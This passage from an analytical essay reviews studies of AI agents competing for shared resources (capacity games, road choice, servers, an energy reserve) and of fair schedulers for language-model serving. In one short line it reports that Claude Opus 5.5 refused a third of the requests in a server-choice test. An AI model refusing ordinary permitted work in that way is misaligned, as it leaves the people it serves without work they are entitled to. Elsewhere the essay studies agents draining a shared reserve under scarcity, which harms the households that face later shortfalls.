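The names are a little misleading, since the Opportunistic agents asked most often and the Aggressive ones had the most success. Three Conservative agents received nothing in 100 rounds, and three Opportunistic agents received nothing despite asking in every round. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If three agents share a capacity of 1 and each asks at random a third of the time, the chance that a given agent gets nothing in 100 rounds is about one in nine million.

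How badly the Conservative agents fared depends on what counts as demand. If only requests count, 90% of the Conservative agents' demand went unmet, compared with 87% for the Opportunistic agents. Under Mori and Johnson's assumption that every agent would like a unit in every round, the unmet shares are 98% and 89%, and the Opportunistic agents got about six times as much as the Conservative ones. Counting only requests makes an agent that has mostly stopped asking look better off, as with the passengers who stopped requesting rides.

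The waiting times are hard to compare because runs lasted from 30 to 100 rounds, and an agent in a 30-round run can't wait more than 30 rounds. The clustering program also used the longest wait to form the groups, so it may have put some agents in the Conservative group partly because their runs were long. Dividing each wait by the length of its run would make the waits comparable.

The groups also partly reflect the agents' instructions. Of the agents with a cautious personality, 58% ended up in the Conservative group. About three-quarters of the optimists ended up in the Opportunistic group, as did about three-quarters of the agents told that patterns repeat.

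### Higher payoffs with less service

An agent in the capacity game earns 1 point if it gets a unit or stays away from an overload, and loses 1 point otherwise. The rule rewards agents for predicting the crowd, so an agent can score well without ever receiving the resource.

The simplest case has three agents, a capacity of 1, and a probability p that each agent asks, independently of the others. There are three kinds of round:

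- Exactly one agent asks, with probability 3p(1 − p)². It gets the unit and is the only winner.
- Exactly two agents ask, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The system overloads, and the third agent wins by staying away.
- None or all of the agents ask, and nobody wins.

The first two probabilities add up to the expected number of winners per round, 3p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. But the system delivers the resource only in the first kind of round, whose probability is highest when p is 1/3. The table adds two fixed schedules for comparison.

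| Behaviour | Resource delivered | Overload | Winners per round | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each asks with probability 1/3 | 44.4% of rounds | 25.9% | 0.67 | −0.56 |
| Each asks with probability 1/2 | 37.5% of rounds | 50% | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| One asks each round, in turn | 100% of rounds | 0% | 1 | −0.33 |
| One stays away each round, in turn | 0% of rounds | 100% | 1 | −0.33 |

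Agents that ask half of the time therefore earn more than agents that ask a third of the time, even though they receive less. The two schedules at the bottom are a more extreme case, because each agent wins one round in three under both, giving them the same average and minimum payoffs, yet nobody waits more than two rounds for a unit under one schedule and nobody ever gets a unit under the other. In either schedule, no agent can raise its payoff in any round by changing only its own choice, so self-interest alone gives the agents no reason to leave the schedule that starves them.

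Mori and Johnson discuss the conflict between the two probabilities and choose 1/3 as their benchmark because overloads can be dangerous in systems such as power grids. But a low overload rate doesn't guarantee good service. At a probability of 1/3, the resource sits idle in 29.6% of rounds, and agents that never asked for it would never overload it. In Mori and Johnson's test, three cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as the benchmark, but this rate doesn't measure how often any agent received a unit.

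They suggest that language models overload the system because similar reasoning leads the models to ask at the same time. Their own data suggest that the overloads happened at least partly because the agents simply asked too often. In groups of three optimists, the system overloaded in 89% of rounds, but the agents' choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated. Independent agents that each asked 80% of the time would overload it about as often.

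### Favoured agents in an overloaded system

The same payoff rule affects the results in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Seven agents ran small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model received only recent request counts and forecast the next one. A separate program turned that forecast into a probability that the agent would request the resource. "Followers" tended to request it when the forecast was within capacity, and "anti-followers" tended to request it when the forecast exceeded capacity.

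When capacity was 1 and agents adapted and formed groups, followers won 84.2% of rounds while the system overloaded in 91.5%. Johnson describes this as individual success alongside collective failure. But the system can deliver a unit only in a round without an overload, so no follower can have received the resource in more than 8.5% of rounds. Followers must therefore have earned their high payoffs mostly by staying away, which won them at least 75.7% of rounds, or about nine-tenths of their wins.

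Whether the system overloaded depended largely on how many agents acted together. The seven agents typically settled into two opposing groups of three, with one left over. A group of three exceeds a capacity of 1 or 2, but fits within a capacity of 4 even if the seventh agent joins it. Diverse models that adapted reduced overloads almost to zero when capacity was more than about half the number of agents, but identical agents that flipped weighted coins did best when it was less than half.

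Overloads were few, but some capacity still went unused. In the version with groups, the average number of requests stayed at three or four per round even when capacity was higher. With a capacity of 6, two or three units would therefore go to waste in a typical round, although every agent could have used one.

### An unequal burden behind a better average

Trip time is a meaningful payoff in road traffic because every driver wants a short trip. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated commuters choosing between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of commuters on that road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

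In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini received a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. Their trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, almost all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched.

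The researchers then mixed agents and people in groups of 20 and gave them the same warning. In groups with 15 agents, the five people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

| Group | Average trip | Agents' average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents | 96 minutes | 96 minutes | – |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 71 minutes | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 20 people | 62 minutes | – | 62 minutes |

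The mixed group had a better average than the group of agents and a shorter trip for the worse-off type of driver, but it was much less equal. A measure based only on gaps would rank the first row higher, even though everyone did badly there. The 71-minute average also doesn't show that agents' trips took 20 minutes longer than they would have with an even split. If the agents were driving for clients, those clients would have longer trips because their agents were predictable.

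### Capacity left unused

Agents can leave capacity idle even when each of them acts sensibly on correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round, and server B could complete two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. Nine agents, each with one unfinished job, then saw a record of one successful request to A and had one round left to choose a server.

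The agents could complete eight of the nine jobs if, for example, seven chose A and two chose B. In most tests, all nine chose A. A lottery then picked six of them, the other three missed the deadline, and B went unused.

| | All nine choose A | Seven choose A, two choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 6 | 8 |
| Lowest chance of success for any agent | 67% | 86% |
| Total unmet share | 33% | 11% |

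All three measures favor the second allocation, which has a higher average, a better chance for the worst-placed agent and less unmet demand. An agent would also gain by leaving the crowd for B, because the only agent to choose B would be certain to succeed.

Five models took part: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After seeing the record, all but Gemini completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs on average, because they sent nearly every request to server A. Gemini completed 4.88 because it sent too many requests to the smaller server.

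All nine agents received identical information, so they had no way to tell who should go where. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, they can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 74%. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not remove the crowding.

A more effective change was to put a random number in each agent's instructions without explaining its purpose. The researchers compared groups in which all agents had the same number with groups in which agents had different numbers. The figures are the average number of jobs completed.

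| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol tended to choose B when its number was high. When the agents in a group had different numbers, this split them between the servers, but when they shared a high number, most of them chose B. Server A received almost the same share of requests overall in both cases (158 and 160 out of 216), so an operator who looked only at each server's overall share would miss the difference. In a separate test with private numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests, and an average of 5.71 jobs were completed.

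Unused capacity doesn't always leave jobs unfinished. If only six jobs remain, A can handle them all, and if there is time for a second round, the agents that miss out can try again. The unused capacity may then cause a delay instead. In another test, neither server had failed and 16 Luna agents could see the previous round's traffic. All of them first chose A. The ten that missed out all moved to B, and the eight still waiting then all moved back to A. The servers eventually completed every job, so the total unmet share was zero, but the group needed four rounds for work that the two servers could have done in two.

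### A shared reserve that runs out

When a resource renews itself, what agents take today also affects how much is available later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts four copies of the same model in charge of four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and can store a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so it needs another 2.75 kWh from the reserve, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when it is half full. Each agent is instructed to keep its own household supplied and has no instruction to preserve the reserve.

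If the reserve can't cover all the requests, every household gets the same fraction of what it asked for. The public grid supplies the rest, which counts as the households' unmet demand. The table compares a reserve that can replace at most 11 kWh a round with one that can replace at most 9.17 kWh.

| Model | Unmet demand over 24 rounds, 11 kWh replaced | Unmet demand over 24 rounds, 9.17 kWh replaced | Average round in which the smaller supply first ran out |
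|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 kWh | 16.8 kWh | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.5 kWh | 39.7 kWh | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.5 kWh | 28.4 kWh | 14.3 |

Even 39.7 kWh of unmet demand is only about 4% of the 960 kWh the four households need over 24 nights. But between 93% and 99% of the unmet demand came in the second half of the run. In 29 of the 30 runs with the smaller supply, the agents effectively emptied the reserve, and an empty reserve does not refill by itself. From then on, a household that stores all its surplus lacks 2.75 kWh every night, or 27.5% of what it needs, unless it switches something off. In a longer run, the unmet share would keep rising from 4% towards 27.5%.

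The proportional rule treats the households equally within each round, so comparing them would show little unfairness. The inequality is between early and late rounds. As with the spare buses and the ambulance, the result depends on the period measured.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the behaviour self-defeating because the same households later suffer the shortages. This self-defeating effect is clearer in the long run than over 24 rounds. The households would have to do without about 1.83 kWh each round, or 44 kWh over the whole run, to keep the smaller supply at its most productive level. The agents' unmet demand was lower than that, although it excludes any electricity use they chose to switch off. The main harm from draining the reserve is that the households end the run with almost nothing left.

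Selfishness alone does not explain the result. The researchers calculated what agents would do if each planned ahead but cared only about its own supply. If each round counted for 95% as much as the one before it, these agents would preserve the reserve. At 90%, they would drain it under scarcity, much as the language models did.

### Larger and newer models

The evidence that more capable models do worse is weak. In the capacity game with four agents and two units, Mori and Johnson report overloads in 72.5% of rounds with the larger models, 53.8% with the smaller ones and 31.25% with random choice. However, they warn that personalities and other settings may also have differed between the larger-model and smaller-model runs.

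Another of their figures is hard to reconcile with the overload rate of 72.5%. In the experiments with four larger models, 19 of 20 agents belonged to the Aggressive group, whose members contributed to an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. When capacity is 2, an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents. If overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent would have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of all rounds.

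More reasoning has had mixed effects. On the two roads, it cut GPT-5.4-mini's average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes. In the energy study, greater reasoning effort made Gemini much better at preserving the reserve but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

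The best evidence on stronger models comes from the server experiments, which used responses collected in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using medium reasoning, both left server B idle after seeing the record of success. Sol did better with private numbers, which suggests that at least some capable models can spread out when something distinguishes them.

The limit of 7.40 jobs applies to any model if all nine agents get the same information, choose independently and have only one round. Better reasoning could bring a group closer to that limit but not past it. To complete eight jobs reliably, the agents need different roles, a way to coordinate or another round. Random numbers don't fully solve this, because too many or too few agents may draw a number that sends them to B. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing a coordinating program that assigns jobs one at a time and tracks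 each server's remaining capacity.

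## AI agents served by one allocator

With a central allocator, agents no longer have to guess what the others will do, but the allocator still has to decide who goes first. The allocator can be a scheduler that divides a server's capacity among agents that all need a language model, or it can be a language model that assigns tasks to other models. The scheduler is an unusually favourable case, because a better order of service can greatly reduce the average finishing time while limiting how much any agent is delayed.

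### First come, first served and equal token counts

A language model reads a prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The server stores intermediate results for every token in a part of memory called the KV cache. When the cache is full, new requests have to wait. Most serving software admits them in order of arrival, so one long job can hold up many short ones, and a client that sends more requests gets more service.

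Many providers therefore limit each client's requests per minute. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared such limits with its own method, the Virtual Token Counter, on ten minutes of traffic from 27 clients. The gap in the table measures how far clients fell behind the best-served client.

| Rule | Average gap in service | Tokens processed per second |
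|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
| At most 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |
| At most 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 779 |

The strictest limit had the smallest gap, but it more than halved the server's output by rejecting requests the server had room for. The token counter narrowed the gap without losing output because it changes only the order of service:

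1. It adds 1 to a client's counter for each input token and 2 for each output token, since output takes more work.
2. When memory becomes free, it admits the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
3. When a client returns after a quiet period, it raises that client's counter to at least the lowest among the clients already waiting.

The third step prevents a client from saving up unused service and claiming it all later. The bus operator did compensate a suburb for earlier days, but that suburb had gone without service its residents wanted, whereas an idle client had requested none.

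Sheng and colleagues prove that if any two clients always have requests waiting, the amount of service they receive can differ by at most a fixed limit, however long this continues. On the server in their main tests, which could hold 10,000 tokens, the limit is 40,000 weighted tokens, equivalent to 20,000 output tokens.

*Equinox* (2025) objects to the method because equal token counts can still hide unequal use of the server. *Justitia*, the scheduling paper that tested a large job against a stream of small ones, measures a request's server use by how much memory it occupies and for how long. For p input tokens and d output tokens, this is pd + d²/2. A request with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens and one with 100 input and 550 output tokens both add 1,200 to the token counter. The memory formula gives 105,000 for the first and 206,250 for the second, almost twice as much.

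### Finishing agents in turn

Equal sharing has a second weakness when users want only the agents' finished results. Suppose agent A needs 60 seconds of the whole server, agent B needs 120, and both arrive at the same time.

| Schedule | A finishes | B finishes | Average | Longest wait with no service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 120 s | 180 s | 150 s | 0 s |
| A, then B | 60 s | 180 s | 120 s | 60 s (B) |
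| B, then A | 180 s | 120 s | 150 s | 120 s (A) |

Compared with equal sharing, serving A first cuts the average by 30 seconds and delays neither agent, while serving B first makes A finish a minute later. Justitia therefore serves agents in the order they would finish under equal sharing, and lets each use as much of the server as it can.

The improvement is possible because equal sharing uses 60 of the first 120 seconds for B's work, which delays A without making B finish any earlier. More generally, by the time an agent finishes under equal sharing, the server has done that agent's work, the work of everyone who finished earlier, and part of the work of those who finish later. Serving agents one at a time in that order postpones the last part. If all the agents arrive together and each can use the whole server, none of them finishes later than under equal sharing.

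Once the switch to serving A and then B has removed the waste, B can finish sooner only if A finishes later. The switch also increases the longest wait from zero to 60 seconds. That doesn't matter to a user waiting for a finished report, but it would matter to one reading the answer as it appears.

In a real test with two agents merging documents, average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later.

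### New arrivals

When all the agents arrive together, the fair finishing order is smallest job first, which also gives the lowest average finishing time. When new agents keep arriving, the fair order can differ from smallest-first, and always choosing the smallest job can starve a large one.

Justitia avoids this with a virtual clock, an idea from network scheduling. The clock runs at full speed when one agent would be active under equal sharing, at half speed when two would be, and so on. Each agent gets a number on arrival, equal to the clock reading plus the size of its job, and the agent with the lowest number goes first. If B arrives alone at time 0, its number is 0 + 120 = 120. If A arrives 30 seconds later, its number is 30 + 60 = 90, so A goes next. If A instead arrives after 80 seconds, its number is 80 + 60 = 140, so B stays ahead. A large job's number never changes, but new small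 jobs get higher numbers as the clock advances, so eventually they go after the large job.

The scheduler has to estimate the size of each job in advance, using a small prediction model for each type of agent. The estimates were off by 53% on average, but the job order still works fairly well when the estimates are wrong. When the experimenters multiplied or divided the true sizes by random factors of up to three, average completion time rose by only 9.5%.

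The main experiments used 300 agents. Of these, 72% were small and 2% were large, and the large ones usually took more than ten minutes. Justitia reduced average completion time by 57.5% compared with the token counter. Only 8% of agents finished later than they would have under the token counter, and their average delay was less than 10%. The worst delay was 26%, which would add about five minutes to a 20-minute job.

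### What the delay bound assumes

*Justitia* also proves that no agent finishes more than 2c + C/M later than it would under ideal equal sharing. Here c is the running time of the longest single request. (The paper defines c as memory multiplied by time, but the proof uses it as a running time.) C is the largest agent's total memory use, summed over time, and M is the size of the memory, so C/M is how long that agent would take with all the memory to itself.

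The bound doesn't grow with the number of competing agents, but it can be large. If the longest request takes 30 seconds and the largest agent needs ten minutes of the whole memory, the bound is 11 minutes, even for an agent that needs only one minute.

The proof assumes that prompts are small compared with the memory, so that the memory is always full when anyone is waiting. In one set of production data, the average request took up 3.2% of a 28.65 GB cache. But Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) calculate in *SAGA* that a long agent session of 32,000 tokens needs about 10.7 GB with a model of similar size, more than a third of that cache.

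The proof also assumes that once an agent stops waiting for memory, it can run all its remaining requests at the same time. This roughly holds for an agent that summarises the parts of a long file in parallel, but not for a coding agent that must read each answer before making its next request. Finally, the proof assumes job sizes are known, although the scheduler only estimates them.

### Higher throughput with longer delays

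Coding agents create a different conflict because they alternate between the model and outside tools. While an agent runs a test or searches the web, the server can either keep that agent's cache, which saves work when the agent returns, or free the memory for another agent.

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measured how keeping the cache affects the agents left waiting. They divide the time each agent takes by the time it would take under equal sharing, so a score of 1 means it got its fair share. For example, an agent that needs 10 minutes alone and always shares one processor with one other agent should take 20 minutes. If it takes 40, its score is 2.

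Continuum, an existing method that keeps caches during tool calls, processed up to 1.5 times as much work as first come, first served on one set of recorded agent sessions and 3.5 times as much on another. But the score of the 99th-percentile agent, one of the worst treated, worsened from 2.7 to 22.9 on the first set and from 3.5 to 25.5 on the second. In another test of cache retention, most agents did better because a few did much worse, with the median score improving from 1.4 to 1.0 and the 99th percentile worsening from 6.6 to 10.7.

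Lee and colleagues' own scheduler, Duru, gives priority to the agents furthest behind their fair share. When memory limits would keep a new agent out, Duru admits it anyway once that agent's score reaches 1. Duru doesn't need to predict how much work remains. Across 15 combinations of models, workloads and hardware, it reduced the 99th-percentile score by 44.4% on average, while its throughput was 91.8% to 127.4% of the baseline's. In one combination, the score got worse because long prompts slowed down other agents' answers, which reordering the queue couldn't fix. The 99th percentile leaves out the worst-treated 1% of agents, so it is a weaker check than the minimum payoff.

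Whether a scheduler improves the average can depend on what the operator averages. Guo and colleagues' scheduler, which treats an agent's whole task as one unit, finished tasks 1.64 times as fast as standard serving software, but its peak throughput was about 30% lower than that of a scheduler designed to maximise throughput. It would therefore improve the average for users waiting on tasks but worsen it for an operator paid by the token.

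### Missed targets and requests that others overtake

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Fairness*, argue that equal resources can give users unequal experiences. A three-second delay is acceptable for a hard mathematics problem but annoying for a simple question. Their scheduler, ExFairS, therefore gives each client a response-time target and scores how badly off the client is:

0.7 × (share of requests that miss the target) + 0.3 × (token use relative to the heaviest user).

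When two clients' scores differ by at least 0.1, ExFairS gives the higher-scoring client more priority in exchange for credits that the other client can use later. In tests on eight processors, ExFairS reduced missed targets by up to 100% and raised throughput by 14% to 21.9%. With 50 clients, first come, first served scored well on equality even though its service collapsed.

The second term of the formula can disadvantage light users. Suppose a heavy user misses no targets, while a light user uses a tenth as many tokens and misses 10% of its targets. The heavy user scores 0.30 and the light user 0.10, so the formula shifts priority to the heavy user.

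ExFairS also lets a high-priority request move ahead of only some of the lower-priority requests in the queue, up to a maximum number of places. Huang and colleagues state that this guarantees that every request is eventually served, but the limit protects a request only when enough others are waiting behind it. If a low-priority request is alone in the queue, a new high-priority request enters in front of it. If another high-priority request arrives each time the server takes one, the low-priority request is never served.

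*Chimera* (2026) describes a more direct safeguard against starvation. Its scheduler counts how many rounds in a row it has passed over each request and moves a request ahead of all normal ones when its count exceeds a threshold. This limits the longest wait unless too many requests exceed the threshold at the same time.

### A language model that hands out work

A language model can also take the dispatcher's place. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents the Social Welfare Function benchmark, in which a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 recipients. The recipients are smaller language models of varying ability, and they are the agents whose outcomes count. A recipient earns a commission for every task, whether or not it succeeds, so its payoff is the number of tasks it receives.

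The 63 sequences each contain 50 questions drawn from mathematics and research problems. A sequence groups questions that favour the same recipients, so efficiency and equality conflict throughout. If a recipient fails, the mayor can give the question to another. After each assignment, the mayor sees everyone's task count and past results.

Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of the task counts, so equal counts score 1. The overall score is efficiency times fairness. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and several simple rules.

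| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2-0711 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok-4-0709 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

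Two simple rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Skill in conversation didn't help much. DeepSeek-V3-0324 ranked first among the models despite being 25th on a public chat leaderboard, and GPT-5-High, which was second on that leaderboard, ranked last.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality. The table could also mean that the models allocated poorly, since none reached an efficiency above 70, while a simple rule reached 122. The fewest-tasks rule beat Grok 4 on both efficiency and equality, so here too a wasteful allocation left room to improve both at once.

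One cause was that some models relied more on recipients' initial test scores than on their actual results. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each recipient had a correlation of 0.88 with the recipient's initial score and only 0.26 with the returns the recipient achieved. A recipient with poor initial scores may then get few chances to show better results.

Adding a warning that unfairness could lead to dismissal raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points in the ten models tested. Requiring shorter explanations made most of the tested models less fair.

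All 20 models date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate differently. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but it tests how models judge their own share, which doesn't show how they would divide work among others. The study gave models a share of some treasure and asked whether they would accept or swap it. The models applied stricter standards than people did, and GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with individual people's answers 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B (67%).

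### Recipients that never get a task

None of the benchmark's three scores would reveal a recipient that never gets a task. The same fairness score can describe very different allocations:

| Tasks received | Fairness | Recipients with no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four get 20 each, eight get 2 each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Six get 16 each, six get none | 0.50 | 6 |
| Eleven get 9 each, one gets none | 0.92 | 1 |

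If any of the 12 recipients gets nothing, the fairness score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. Only a higher score shows that every recipient got something, and no model came close. GPT-5-High's average of 0.415 could mean that seven recipients got nothing or that all 12 got something. The rule that favours high returns had a higher overall score than any model, but its fairness score was 0.250, the same as if three recipients had shared the tasks equally and the other nine had got none.

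The mayor already sees task counts after each assignment. Researchers could use these counts to report how many recipients were never served, and the order of assignments to report the longest wait. A program could also use the counts to enforce a minimum, as in the health-visit schedules, without relying on the model's judgement. Guaranteeing each recipient one task in every 24 would commit half of the assignments and let the model choose who gets the rest.
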